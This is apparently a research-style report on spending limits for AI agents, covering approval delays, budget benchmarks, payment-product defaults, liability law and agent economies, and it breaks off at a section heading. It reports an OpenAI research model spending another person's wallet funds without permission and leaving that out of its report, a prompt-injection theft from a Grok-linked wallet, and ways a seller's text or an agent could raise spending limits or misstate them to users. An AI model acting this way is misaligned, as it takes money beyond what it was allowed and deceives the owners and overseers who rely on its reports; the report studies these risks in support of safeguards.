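Public incident records also include the theft of roughly $175,000 that Spark described. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) values the stolen tokens at $150,000 to $200,000. The attacker took them from a wallet linked to Grok, xAI's AI model. A developer at Bankr, the service that had set up the wallet, said 80% of the funds had been recovered, according to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*. CryptoSlate notes that this recovery depended on people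 cooperating after the transfer, not on limits set beforehand.

A limit on the agent's own wallet also cannot stop it from spending someone else's money. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes a case that OpenAI disclosed. On 26 June, an internal research model was working on a cryptocurrency trading app and needed tokens to pay fees on a test network. OpenAI had not given it a funded wallet or permission to spend tokens. The model found another person's wallet and used it to pay the fees.

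The tokens had little real-world value. According to OpenAI's logs, the model considered whether it had permission and decided the spending was acceptable, partly because the tokens had no cash value. It then left the payment out of its final report. OpenAI discovered the spending on 25 September, 13 weeks later, during an audit of earlier runs. It has since blocked internet access in similar tests and set up alerts for any model that goes online without permission.

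## What do spending limits cost an agent on a long task?

A limit tight enough to stop a thief can also stop the agent from finishing its work. The payment system may refuse a purchase that the task needs. The agent may have to wait for approval, or its card or mandate may expire halfway through the job. An agent that tries to stay under a limit may also make worse choices, such as paying more in total to keep each payment small. An agent may get through two purchases without any of these problems, but probably not forty.

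The cost of a refusal depends on what the agent has already bought. Suppose the shop owner's agent has paid $180 for hosting and $190 for a translation when the card declines the payment for the photographs. The owner has spent $370 on a website that isn't ready to open. If the card had declined the first purchase, the owner would have lost almost nothing. An agent can reduce this risk by collecting prices for everything before it pays for anything.

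Some refusals are useful. The APEX test described earlier blocked many over-budget requests, but its results don't show how many of those purchases the agents needed.

### Waiting for approval

Suppose an agent makes *n* purchases, each purchase needs approval with probability *q*, and the owner takes *W* hours to answer. If the agent stops work each time, the expected delay in hours is

*n* × *q* × *W*.

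If an agent makes 40 purchases, each with a 10% chance of needing approval, and each approval takes three hours, the expected delay is 40 × 0.1 × 3 = 12 hours. If the purchases are independent, the chance that the agent never has to stop is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%. There is also a 10% chance that it stops at least seven times, which would delay the task by 21 hours or more.

In practice, the purchases that need approval may cluster, for example because one supplier charges more than the others. The average delay is still 12 hours, but jobs with no stops and jobs with very many stops both become more likely.

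The agent can save time by asking about several purchases at once. If it asks in batches of *m*, the expected delay is

(*n* ÷ *m*) × *W* × (1 − (1 − *q*)ᵐ).

It can also do other work while it waits. The table assumes that the owner answers a batch as quickly as a single request.

| How the agent asks | Expected delay |
|---|---|
| One purchase at a time | 12 hours |
| Four batches of ten | 7.8 hours |
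| One batch of forty | 3 hours |
| One at a time, with two hours of other work during each wait | 4 hours |

Requesting approval for all purchases in a single batch only works if the agent knows at the start what it will buy and at what price. The owner may also read a list of forty purchases less carefully than a single request. Doing other work while it waits only helps the agent if that work doesn't depend on the purchase. The agent can write product pages while it waits for the photographs, but it can't upload the site before it has hosting. The owner may also refuse a purchase that the agent has already planned around.

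Waiting also makes credentials more likely to expire. Suppose the agent needs 16 hours of work and its mandate lasts 24 hours, the low end of the range in Mastercard's Verifiable Intent. That leaves eight hours for waiting. If each approval takes three hours, the mandate will expire before the agent finishes if three or more purchases need approval. With the same 40 purchases, the chance of that is about 78%. The owner then has to approve a new mandate, which could take another three hours. A mandate that lasts a week would avoid this, but a thief who copied the agent's key could use it for up to a week.

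Approval requests can expire too. An owner who usually takes three hours to answer would miss most requests from Link, which allows 30 minutes.

### Worse choices under a ceiling

Suppose the hosting company charges $240 for a year or $25 a month, and the agent's card has a $200 per-transaction ceiling. The card declines the annual plan, so the agent signs up for the monthly one. Twelve monthly payments come to $300, so the ceiling adds $60 to the owner's bill. The agent could have asked the owner to approve the annual plan. If the answer takes three hours, asking is worthwhile unless the delay costs the owner more than $20 an hour.

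The monthly plan is cheaper if the owner needs the site for nine months or less. The owner therefore can't tell from the payment record alone whether the agent chose badly. They would need to know which other plans the agent considered and why it rejected them.

The wording of a budget can also change what an agent buys. *ComboShoppingBench* (2026) tested 22 agent configurations on 291 tasks of filling a shopping basket within a budget. When the request gave a maximum, 85% of the baskets met it, and when it gave a range, 87% fell within it. When it gave an approximate amount, using the word "around", only 49% came close enough, often because the agent spent too little. The agents seem to have treated the target as a maximum. An owner who wants a gift basket worth about $200 may get a better result by asking for one between $180 and $220.

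Agents sometimes buy too cautiously even without a spending limit. In Vending-Bench 2, a test by Andon Labs, an agent runs a simulated vending machine for a year. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 finished 12th. The model placed only orders too small for wholesale prices, and it suspected throughout that its suppliers and customers were part of a test. If an agent with a $200 limit did the same, its owner might wrongly blame the limit.

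### Experiments with purchase budgets

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of how payment limits affect the number of tasks agents finish, using the same tasks under several limits. The closest studies either use one payment budget per task or vary a budget for something other than purchases.

*Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) tested 12 AI models on 80 tasks that required buying data from simulated sellers. The agents paid with real USDC through x402, and each task had its own budget, only a few cents in the published examples. On the 27 tasks where the main challenge was getting the right data within budget, the models passed 304 of 324 attempts (93.8%). This suggests that a capable agent can succeed on a small budget if it is large enough for the task, but the study can't show how the results would change with a different budget, and it ran each model only once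 per task.

In one of its tasks, a smaller budget could have done harm. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had each spent $0.012 of a $0.024 budget when a seller asked them to pay again for a document they had already bought. Opus refused and bought the document from another seller for $0.010, bringing its total to $0.022. Sonnet paid the first seller another $0.001 and failed the task. With a budget of $0.020, the only purchase Opus could have afforded was the wrong one, paying the first seller again.

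*EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with different budgets. The agents answered questions by buying help at fixed prices in made-up units. A local search cost 18 units, a web search 70 and a "deep research" tool 260. On 115 questions that required deep research, the cheapest successful approach cost about 322 units. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 used deep research on none of these questions when its budget was 202 units, on one when it was 370 and on three when it was 644. The smallest budget made success impossible, but raising it barely helped because the model usually answered or gave up without buying anything.

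On another 72 questions, a cheap search was enough. Larger budgets mainly led the models to spend more:

| Model | Average spending with a budget of 90 | With a budget of 240 | With a budget of 480 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 34 | 62 | 90 |
| Claude Sonnet | 122 | 161 | 191 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 116 | 191 | 248 |

Gemini bought unnecessary deep research on 1.4% of the questions with the smallest budget and 19.4% with the largest. When the limit was 90 units, Claude Sonnet and Gemini spent more than that on average, which was possible because the benchmark marks overspending as a failure but doesn't prevent it. These models are well behind the best ones of late 2026, and the benchmark tested purchases of research tools, not hosting plans. Still, the results suggest that a stalled agent may not need more money, and that giving an agent a larger budget than it needs may do harm.

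### Budgets for computing

Many more studies limit the computing an agent uses. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the agent's internal budget, as opposed to an external budget for the money, time or stock that its actions use up.

A tight internal budget can greatly reduce what an agent achieves. The main test in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* used 136 programming tasks and a cap that allowed about two attempts at each. The cap lowered the share of successful runs from 73.5% to 53.5% and cut the text tokens used per solved task from 13,720 to 1,179. A tight purchase budget might also cause failures, for example if the agent buys the wrong photographs and can't afford to replace them. But the 20-point drop doesn't predict how often that would happen, because extra computing usually allows another attempt at the same problem, whereas a purchase may be something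 the task requires, such as a website's domain name.

The two budgets also affect each other. In Chen and colleagues' research tasks, Claude Fable 5.2 spent an average of $2.20 per question on computing and less than one cent on data. An agent that searches at length for a seller within its payment limit could easily spend more on computing than it saves on the purchase.

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) found the same imbalance in a more realistic setting. Seven agents each had $300 and 72 hours to make money. Together they spent about $360 of their $2,100 on real transactions, while their computing cost about $2,800. They earned nothing, and most were asleep for more than half the time. A higher payment limit would probably not have helped.

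### Agents that run businesses

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* comes closer to a long task with real purchasing decisions. An agent starts with $500, finds suppliers, orders stock and sets prices. It pays a $2 daily fee, and the test ends early if it misses the fee for more than 10 days in a row. The agent's balance is its only spending limit. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra ended the year with an average of $15,515 and GPT-6 Sol with $14,428, while Claude Opus 5.5 reached $9,235.

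Every agent began with $500, so the starting balance doesn't explain these differences. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the same year. The models seem to lose more through poor prices and weak planning than through a lack of money.

The test shows why a lifetime budget works badly for some tasks. If the $500 were a lifetime budget instead of a starting balance, the agent would have to stop ordering stock after spending $500, even if the machine had already earned the money back. For an agent that also sells, the owner could instead limit spending minus sales revenue. The agent could then keep restocking, but a mistake could cost the owner the revenue as well as the original $500.

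In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models each started five real businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business had $1,000, a bank account and a debit card. All 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra's businesses lost the least, $89 on average, but sold nothing. Claude Fable 5.2's businesses made 11 of the 12 sales and lost $203 on average. Astra filed 21 requests for human help, although the businesses were supposed to run without it.

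The largest loss was $503, so the $1,000 limit probably wasn't the main obstacle. But Astra's result suggests that, under approval rules, an agent that asks for help too readily can spend much of a short project waiting. It may still rank first if the score counts only money lost.

A direct test of payment limits could borrow from *RSIGym* (2026), an environment in which agents do AI research on a limited budget. Its services check the budget before each paid operation, and researchers can change the total budget while keeping everything else the same. A similar test for purchases would need realistic sellers, including dishonest ones, because a limit that blocks useful purchases may also block fraud.

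### Does it help to show an agent its remaining budget?

An agent that can see its remaining budget can avoid planning payments that are certain to fail. According to Dakota's *Get a mandate's remaining budget (BETA)*, an agent that schedules a payment without checking may not discover until the due date that it is over budget. By then days may have passed, and the payee is still unpaid.

The remaining amount Dakota reports already subtracts scheduled payments. In its sample response, the agent has spent 4,500 in the month and scheduled another 1,000, which leaves 14,500. If Dakota ignored the scheduled payment, the agent would see 15,500 and might schedule a payment of 15,000 that Dakota would later refuse. The agent has to check both the limit for each payee and the limit for all payees together. Dakota doesn't reserve the remaining amount when the agent looks it up, so another payment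 could use it first.

It is less clear whether knowing its remaining budget helps an agent plan. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, studied agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web. After each search, a "Budget Tracker" told the agent how many searches and page visits it had used and how many remained. With a limit of 100 each, the tracker raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on one set of questions from 12.6% to 14.6%. With a limit of 10 each, the agent with the tracker reached 12.8%, about the same as the agent without it at the limit of 100, and cost 31.3% less. Without the tracker, the agent stopped after an average of 14 searches, even when it could make 100.

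*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* found no such benefit for programming. Agents that saw a countdown of their remaining tokens at every turn solved the task in 58.0% of runs, compared with 58.7% for agents that saw an unrelated message. The different tasks may partly explain why the results differ. The search agents could decide how much of a generous allowance to use, while the programming agents had enough for only about two attempts. Liu and colleagues also gave their agent short advice on using its budget, and they compared their tracker with no message at all, so some of the improvement may have come from adding any text.

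Other studies suggest that many models need more than a stated budget to manage their spending well. In *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), most models used a tool less when its price rose but still consistently exceeded their stated budget. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) found that Qwen3.5 models performed poorly within budgets for steps, tokens and calls to other services, even though they could see those budgets. The models succeeded more often and overspent less after training that rewarded them for finishing within budget.

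Agents are also poor at predicting how much more money they will need. Lin and colleagues paused recordings of five models at work and asked each model to estimate the remaining cost or declare the task impossible. The models underestimated the cost more often than they overestimated it. In runs that eventually failed, the models still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. An agent like this may ask for more money only when it has almost run out, and then has to stop until the owner answers.

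One of Lin and colleagues' tests was closer to purchasing. The models managed a simulated warehouse for 24 weeks and had to predict costs in dollars. The true remaining cost fell within the range they gave only 17% to 50% of the time, depending on the model. A simple projection from past spending was often about as accurate. If the agent has spent *S* after *k* of *n* purchases, this method predicts a total of

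*S* × *n* ÷ *k*.

If an agent with a $2,000 budget has spent $650 after 10 of 40 purchases, its projected total is $2,600. The owner can then raise the budget or cut the project while 30 purchases remain. The projection would be too high if the agent bought the most expensive items first.

### Fewer stops and more exposure

An owner can reduce these costs by giving the agent more freedom, but this usually raises the exposure, meaning the most the owner could lose before approving anything else. Suppose the 40 purchases total $2,000, with thirty at $20 each, six at $100 and four at $200. The table shows what happens if the owner approves only purchases above a certain amount and takes three hours each time.

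| Approval needed above | Approvals | Total wait | Spending the agent needs without approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 10 | 30 hours | $600 |
| $150 | 4 | 12 hours | $1,200 |
| $250 | 0 | None | $2,000 |

Raising the threshold from $50 to $150 saves 18 hours and adds $600 to the exposure. Raising it again to $250 saves another 12 hours but adds $800, so the second increase saves less time per dollar of added exposure. If the owner thinks there is a 1% chance of losing all of the added exposure, the first increase costs $6 on average and the second $8. Both would then be easy to justify if the delay matters, but 1% may be too low for an agent that reads text from unknown sellers.

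As with a per-transaction ceiling, these exposure figures hold only if the owner also sets a budget for the total spent without approval.

A budget for the whole task can also keep the agent from having to stop. Suppose the owner allows $500 a week for four weeks, and the task requires four $200 purchases. If all four come up in the first week, the agent has to stop after two. A single $2,000 budget lets it continue. The most the agent can spend over the four weeks stays the same, but the possible loss in the first week rises from $500 to $2,000.

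The owner could set the task budget well above the expected cost, so that only unusual tasks reach it. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) set caps of $3 to $10 on the computing cost of each task. No capped run reached its limit, and the most expensive cost $2.66. Of 240 uncapped runs of a different agent, only four cost more than $5, though one cost $12.66. An owner with similar records of past purchases could choose a budget that interrupts only the few most expensive tasks, but a higher budget also lets a thief spend more.

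If the agent knows its large purchases in advance, the owner can approve the four $200 purchases together at the start and reserve the money for each on its own card or mandate, limited to one supplier and $200. The agent then waits three hours once instead of four times. Without further approval, it can spend $1,200 on small purchases and $800 with the chosen suppliers. The total exposure is $2,000, the same as with no approvals, but a thief couldn't send the $800 to a stranger. The agent could still buy the wrong product from one of the suppliers, and if it found a cheaper supplier, it would have to ask before spending the reserved money there.

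The owner can also start with a low threshold and raise it as the agent builds a good record. Chen and colleagues recommend basing an agent's authority on its measured performance. A short record is weak evidence, though. After 10 purchases without a mistake, the agent's true error rate could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. After 100, that figure falls to 3%.

Success on ordinary purchases may also be a poor guide to how an agent handles dishonest sellers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed all of Chen and colleagues' budget tasks but only 26.9% of the tasks designed to trick it. It paid all nine times a seller charged it twice for the same data, while Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine repeat charges it faced. An owner who raises limits after a run of routine purchases could therefore be giving more money to an agent that has never dealt with a dishonest seller. If the owner or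 the agent's developer switches models, the new one should start at the low limit.

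## Who sets the limits, who can raise them and who pays when they fail?

In most of these products, the person or business whose money is at stake can choose the limit. An employer sets it on a company card, and a developer sets it on a payment session. Mastercard introduced an option in September 2026 that lets cardholders give an agent a virtual card and then cap its spending, restrict it to certain retailers or require approval before checkout (Sataua, 2026, *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout*). If nobody sets a limit, the provider's default applies.

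### Published defaults

Stripe Projects lets an agent sign up for hosting, databases and other services on a developer's behalf. According to Cloudflare (2026), which sells through it, Stripe limits the agent to $100 a month per provider by default. Kernel, another seller, which rents out web browsers for agents, puts the default at "often $50" in its guide *Stripe Projects*. Stripe may have changed the amount, or it may vary between accounts.

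Developers can replace the default with their own "global" limit, but Stripe explains that it applies to each provider separately, so an agent that uses three providers under a $100 limit can spend $300 a month. Using all of the more than 60 providers Stripe lists would allow over $6,000. Developers can also set a limit for each provider so that the limits add up to the intended budget, but any provider without its own limit still gets the global one. If the shop owner allows four providers $25 each and leaves the global limit at $100, a fifth could charge $100, as much as the other four combined.

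A wallet described in human.tech's *Policy Controls* starts with no spending limit. The owner has to approve every transaction if two-factor authentication is on, but without it a new account seems to have neither a limit nor an approval requirement.

| Product | Default | Most an agent can spend in a month under the default |
|---|---|---|
| Circle agent wallet | 100 USDC a month | 100 USDC |
| Stripe Projects | $100 a month per provider, according to Cloudflare | $100 for each provider it uses |
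| Stripe card for an agent | $500 a day | $15,000 over 30 days |
| human.tech wallet | No limit | Whatever the owner approves, or the whole balance if approval is off |

An owner who relies on defaults could therefore expose 150 times as much money with a Stripe card as with a Circle wallet. In FluxaPay's *Spend Limit (per agent)*, an owner who sets an agent's monthly limit to 0 to stop all spending would instead turn the limit off.

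### Raising a limit

A spending limit does not constrain an agent that can edit it, because the agent can raise the limit whenever it would block a payment. The owner can rely only on the lowest limit that the agent cannot change. If the agent can edit its $100 cap but not the $500 limit on the card behind it, it can spend up to $500. If it can edit both, only the account's balance or credit line stops it.

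An agent that is logged in to Stripe Projects as the developer may be able to raise its own spending limit. The developer changes the limit with a typed command, and agents use the same set of commands. Including the new amount in the command skips the prompts, and Stripe's instructions don't mention a separate confirmation by a person.

Sellers can also supply text for agents to read in Stripe Projects. Kernel uses this text to warn that its $200 plan may exceed the default limit, and to tell the agent to check the limit or ask the developer to raise it. That advice is sensible, but a dishonest seller could instead tell the agent to run the command that raises the limit.

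Circle emails one code to log in to the wallet and another to confirm a new limit, so Circle's *Quickstart* warns users never to give an agent unrestricted access to their email. Circle's instructions for agents have differed on who should enter the confirmation code. The *Skill* tells the agent to confirm the amounts with the user and then enter the code in the waiting program. In the version published as skills.sh's *agent-wallet-policy*, a human enters the code in their own terminal, which is safer. An agent that handles the code could tell the user it is requesting a limit of $50 a day but actually request $5,000, and the user might not notice unless the email shows the new amount.

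Polygon, which runs a blockchain network, has the owner review the limits on a web page and enter a six-digit code there. The agent can then spend within those limits for six months. The owner at least sees the limits before approving them. But the code appears in the terminal, where the agent may be able to read it, so the agent must not be able to use the approval page.

For companies, Fireblocks recommends two approvers for every policy change, so that nobody can widen an agent's authority "silently". If each approver would miss a bad change one time in ten, and they judge it independently, both would miss it one time in a hundred. A second approver who trusts the first adds much less protection. A shop owner who works alone can't use this safeguard, but may not need to raise the limit as often. FluxaPay, for example, lets the user approve a single payment above the monthly limit without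 changing the limit.

### What people would let an agent do

Few people say they would let an agent buy things alone, even within limits. Mastercard's *Encoding trust* (May 2026) presents a survey of 26,000 people in 16 countries, apparently taken from the consultancy Accenture. Of those surveyed, 74% were open to AI completing specific shopping tasks at their request, and 32% to AI deciding what to buy while they paid. Only 9% were open to AI buying independently "with guardrails set by the consumer".

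A survey commissioned by the payments company ACI Worldwide had a similar result. Sataua reports that 7% of US and UK fashion shoppers would let an AI assistant buy without approval under preset conditions, and more than half were uncomfortable with AI buying for them at all. Both surveys asked about general willingness, apparently without naming an amount. Someone who wouldn't let an agent choose a $400 coat might still let it reorder $10 of printer paper.

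People also care about which account the money comes from. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026) reports that 52% of consumers want to choose how they pay when an agent is about to make a $300 purchase. Companies are cautious too. Among finance chiefs, 57% require a second approval or a confirming call, although that figure covers outgoing payments in general, not just those made by agents.

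### JPMorgan's block

JPMorgan Chase has gone further than setting limits. In October 2026 its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank was blocking outside AI agents from logging in to customers' accounts or acting on them. *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (Hong, 2026) reports that he cited security risks. A month later, PYMNTS, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the bank also blocks agents from shopping with credit card numbers that customers have given them. Agents were already using cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup.

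The reported block does not rule out tokens made for agents, which let a card network identify the agent in a way that a bare card number doesn't. J.P. Morgan Payments, the bank's payments business, told This Week in Fintech that it was designing its controls to fit emerging standards, and that who or what authorised a purchase was becoming as important as how the customer pays. This suggests the bank objects mainly to agents it can't identify, though the statement doesn't commit the bank to accepting any particular credential.

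Stripe completes agents' purchases with a one-time virtual card, according to PYMNTS. The card is a safer credential for the customer, but merchants say it counts as a commercial card and costs them more to accept.

### Mistakes outside and inside the mandate

Suppose an agent's owner lets it spend up to $150 on photographs. The agent might spend $180, which the owner never allowed, or it might spend $140 on the wrong photographs. US law gives the owner little help with the wrong purchase and may not help much with the overspending.

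The main federal rules for debit cards and bank transfers are the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its implementing rule, Regulation E. They limit a consumer's liability for unauthorised transfers, for example to $50 if the consumer reports a stolen card within two business days of discovering the theft. But a transfer generally doesn't count as unauthorised if the consumer gave the card or password to the person who made it. Under the regulation's official commentary, this applies even when that person exceeds the authority given, and the consumer remains fully liable until they tell the bank that the person may no longer make transfers. If the same reasoning covers AI agents, the owner would have to pay the full $180. Cancelling the agent's access with the company that runs it might not end the owner's liability, because the bank would not know.

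These rules cover only personal accounts, so a shop's business account would depend mostly on its contract with the bank.

The Truth in Lending Act limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50. Use is unauthorised only if the user had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder did not benefit. The agent may have had apparent authority, because the owner gave it a card to buy photographs and the photo library may reasonably have believed that it could spend $180. Whether it did depends on state law and on what the library could see.

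Both laws also assume that a "person" made the payment. A court could treat the agent as its owner's tool and decide that the owner made the payment, or it could decide that the company running the agent did. No court appears to have settled this. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments*, a paper that followed a symposium in autumn 2025, has a chapter on what existing US rules do and don't cover.

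Theft of the agent's credential is easier to classify than prompt injection, because the thief had no authority from anyone. In a prompt injection, the attacker never obtains the card, and the owner's own agent makes the payment after reading false instructions. The owner could argue that this is fraud, and the bank could answer that an authorised agent made the payment.

The owner probably bears the loss on the $140 purchase. A cardholder can dispute a charge for goods that never arrive or differ from what the seller agreed to supply, but here the seller delivered what the agent ordered. The owner would have to rely on the seller's return policy or on a claim against the agent's provider, whose terms may exclude such claims.

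### What banks and card networks promise

Several large US banks have recently changed their terms to make customers responsible for their agents' mistakes, according to the Swedish news report *Bankerna* (Colliander, 2026). Under Wells Fargo terms that took effect on 24 November, the bank may treat a request made through an outside AI tool as if it came directly from the customer, and it may block such tools, according to the bank's summary, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026). *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the new section as treating an agent's transactions as authorised by the customer "without further verification".

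Wells Fargo already had a similar rule for human delegates. The May version of its *Online Access Agreement* (2026) makes customers responsible for everything a delegate does on their account, including transactions they "did not want or intend", except where the law prohibits holding them responsible. The exception matters because consumers cannot sign away their rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. If the May agreement conflicts with a customer's separate card agreement, the card agreement generally prevails, so the new section may not decide a dispute over a credit card purchase.

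American Express made a more generous promise in April 2026, when it pledged to protect cardholders from erroneous purchases by agents registered with it, as Fortune (2026) reported. Mastercard told Sataua that card protections "would be the same in an agentic-powered transaction". When asked who would be responsible for an incorrect or unauthorised purchase, Mastercard pointed to the records in Verifiable Intent and did not say who would pay.

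Records could at least show what the customer asked for. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), on a discussion at a banking conference in November, notes that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. In the photograph example, the bank would see the $180 payment but not the $150 limit. An owner who might want to dispute a payment should keep a copy of the instruction that the agent cannot edit.

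### The UK and the EU

Under UK and EU law, a bank generally has to refund a payment quickly if the payer did not consent to it. If a card or password was lost or stolen, the payer may have to cover the first £35 in the UK or €50 in the EU, and more if the payer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. A record showing that someone used the right credentials does not necessarily prove that the payer consented.

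This may give the owner a stronger argument over the $180 payment, because they consented to only $150. The bank could reply that the owner consented to whatever the agent did when they gave it access. Munday's view on the Bank of England staff blog is that whoever deploys an agent remains legally responsible for it. That supports the bank's argument more than the owner's, but a staff blog has no legal force.

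The UK also requires banks to reimburse many customers who are tricked into sending a bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. It is unclear whether tricking only the customer's agent counts as tricking the customer. The scheme does not cover card or stablecoin payments.

### Who gains from a higher limit

Payment companies usually earn a percentage of what people spend, so a higher limit can bring them more revenue. Suppose a company earns $3 on a $100 purchase that a lower limit would have blocked. If it had to refund every mistaken purchase in full, it would lose money once more than 3% of such purchases were mistakes. If the customer bears the loss, the company keeps its $3 even when the purchase is a mistake, at least until customers stop trusting agents.

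American Express seems to be counting on that trust. When asked what covering agents' errors would cost, one of its executives told Fortune that agents would improve and that confident customers would make more transactions. A company that pays for agents' mistakes also has a reason to keep limits tight while agents are unreliable.

Sellers can gain from higher limits. Kernel, for example, cannot sell its $200 plan to a developer whose limit is $50, so it has a reason to suggest raising the limit, even if the developer also needs the plan.

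Banks also earn fees from card purchases, but they bear some of the fraud. In figures that Mastercard appears to take from Accenture, 78% of financial institutions expect agents to increase fraud significantly. JPMorgan has responded by refusing some agent payments, while Wells Fargo's new terms move losses to customers. *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams* (Revell, 2026) reports that a coalition of banks warned in September that shopping agents were outpacing consumer protections and could expose card details. Banks also have a commercial reason to be wary of outside agents, since they are building their own AI assistants (Colliander).

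The published amounts don't show that these incentives have pushed limits up. The $100 and $50 figures for Stripe Projects come from different sellers, and Kernel's is undated, so they don't show whether limits rose or fell. In *Stripe Projects adds new agent integrations, more providers, and custom developer controls* (June 2026), Banna announced separate limits for each provider and suggested tighter ones for AI models and higher ones for production hosting. This gave developers more choice but didn't necessarily raise the amounts they allow.

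The amount an agent can spend may still grow when the limit stays the same. Stripe Projects had 49 providers in June and more than 60 by late November, so with a monthly limit of $100 per provider, the most an agent could spend rose from $4,900 to over $6,000 a month. Approval rules can loosen too. Link, for example, began to offer budgets in place of approval for every purchase.

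## Can spending limits cap the value that accumulates in an agent economy?

A spending limit restricts what an agent pays out, so it cannot by itself cap how much value builds up among agents that trade with one another. An effective cap would also have to restrict what agents receive and hold.

### Sandbox economies and permeability

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) call an agent economy a "sandbox economy" and classify such economies by origin and permeability. Origin is whether someone built the economy on purpose, for example to test agents safely, or it arose unplanned as people adopted agents. Permeability is how much events inside the sandbox economy can affect the human economy, and vice versa.

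In an unplanned, fully permeable agent economy, agents take part in the existing human economy. Tomašev and colleagues think current trends lead roughly to this outcome. They also think a completely sealed economy would be useless, because its agents could not trade with people or ordinary businesses. They therefore look for ways to partially separate the two economies, such as special currencies for agents that people could exchange for dollars under supervision.

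Events outside an agent economy can also disrupt its payments. In April 2026, after an attack on the cryptocurrency project KelpDAO, a large stablecoin lending market almost ran out of money for withdrawals for four days. *AgentBank* (Xiang, Perešíni and colleagues, 2026) simulated agents that kept their payment money in that market. In the simulation, 4.8% of the agents' payments by value failed during the freeze, even without an unusual rush to withdraw.

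*Virtual Agent Economies* calls for guardrails to be set in advance because agents can make thousands of decisions before a person can react. Its main precedent is the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading probably triggered a sudden fall in share prices. Xiang and colleagues modelled a run on a bank for agents, assuming that automated depositors typically react to bad news in one minute and human depositors in six hours. The automated depositors emptied the bank's reserve in 27 seconds, and the human depositors took 2.6 hours. The exact times depend on those assumptions, but an employee deciding whether to pause withdrawals would probably be too late to stop the automated run.

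Permeability also results from many people's choices, so no company can reduce it alone. Agreement will probably be harder to reach once many businesses depend on open access.

### Proposals that come close to a cap

*Virtual Agent Economies* does not propose payment limits as a cap on an economy's size, although it argues that agent markets become harder to keep separate from the rest of the economy as they handle a larger share of economic activity. It comes closest when it discusses community currencies, which groups issue for use among their members. A group could forbid members to exchange its currency for other money, or set a low limit on such exchanges. This would keep the benefits local, but members and their agents could still hold any amount of the currency.

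Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) come closer to proposing a cap on accumulated value in *Distributional AGI Safety*. They worry that a group of agents could become far more capable than any of its members and use its resources to resist control. To prevent any agent, group or owner from amassing outsized power and computing resources, they suggest taxes on excessive accumulation and quotas for agents that monopolise computing resources, but they give no figures. These measures would limit each participant's share but not the total, since a thousand equally rich agents could together hold any amount.

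In *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy*, Baxi (2026) proposes a ceiling on the total penalties an agent would owe if it broke all its current contracts. The ceiling depends on how well the agent resists manipulation and follows constraints in tests. With a $1,000 ceiling, an agent could take on ten contracts with penalties of $100 each, complete them, keep the payment and take on ten more. The ceiling does not limit how much the agent can save this way.

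Other proposals focus on outgoing payments. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends spending caps, time limits, lists of permitted counterparties and emergency revocation for agent wallets, but does not list a cap on receipts or balances. The wallet caps briefly suggested on the Bank of England staff blog, mentioned earlier, may be an exception.

None of these works calculates whether payment limits would cap the total. The analysis below is this reference's own, except where it cites a source.

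### What changes the total

Suppose agents' accounts hold *M* dollars in total at the start of a day. During the day, *F* dollars enter from people and businesses outside, *C* dollars are new money created inside, and *X* dollars leave. The total at the end of the day is

*M* + *F* + *C* − *X*.

Payments between agents don't appear in the formula because they cancel out. *ClawCoin* (2026) calculates a single agent's next balance as its current balance plus revenue minus operating costs. When these balances are added across all agents, a payment from one to another counts once as revenue and once as a cost. *AI Agent Economics* (2026) applies the same rule in a simulation, where transfers between agents leave the total unchanged, completed tasks add to it, and running costs reduce it.

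A limit on payments between agents slows the circulation of money but doesn't cap the total they hold. If 100 agents hold $100 each and each pays $100 a day to another agent, they make $10,000 of payments daily. A daily limit of $10 per agent cuts that to $1,000, but the agents still hold $10,000 between them.

The volume of payments can far exceed the value that wallets keep. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) traced x402 payments on the Base blockchain in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* In November 2025, three wallets paid themselves about 27 million times, which left their balances unchanged. In another case, a group of 337 wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single address, which received $415,765 and sent $408,848 of it back to the wallet that had funded the group.

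Money created inside the agent economy is harder to control. Agents could issue their own currency, or a bank could lend out their deposits. Suppose agents deposit $1 million in a bank that keeps 10% in reserve and puts the other $900,000 into a lending market. If other agents borrow all of it, agents' accounts will hold $1.9 million, though only $1 million came from outside and the borrowers owe the rest. A limit on deposits from outside would not cover the additional $900,000.

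### How a spending cap can raise holdings

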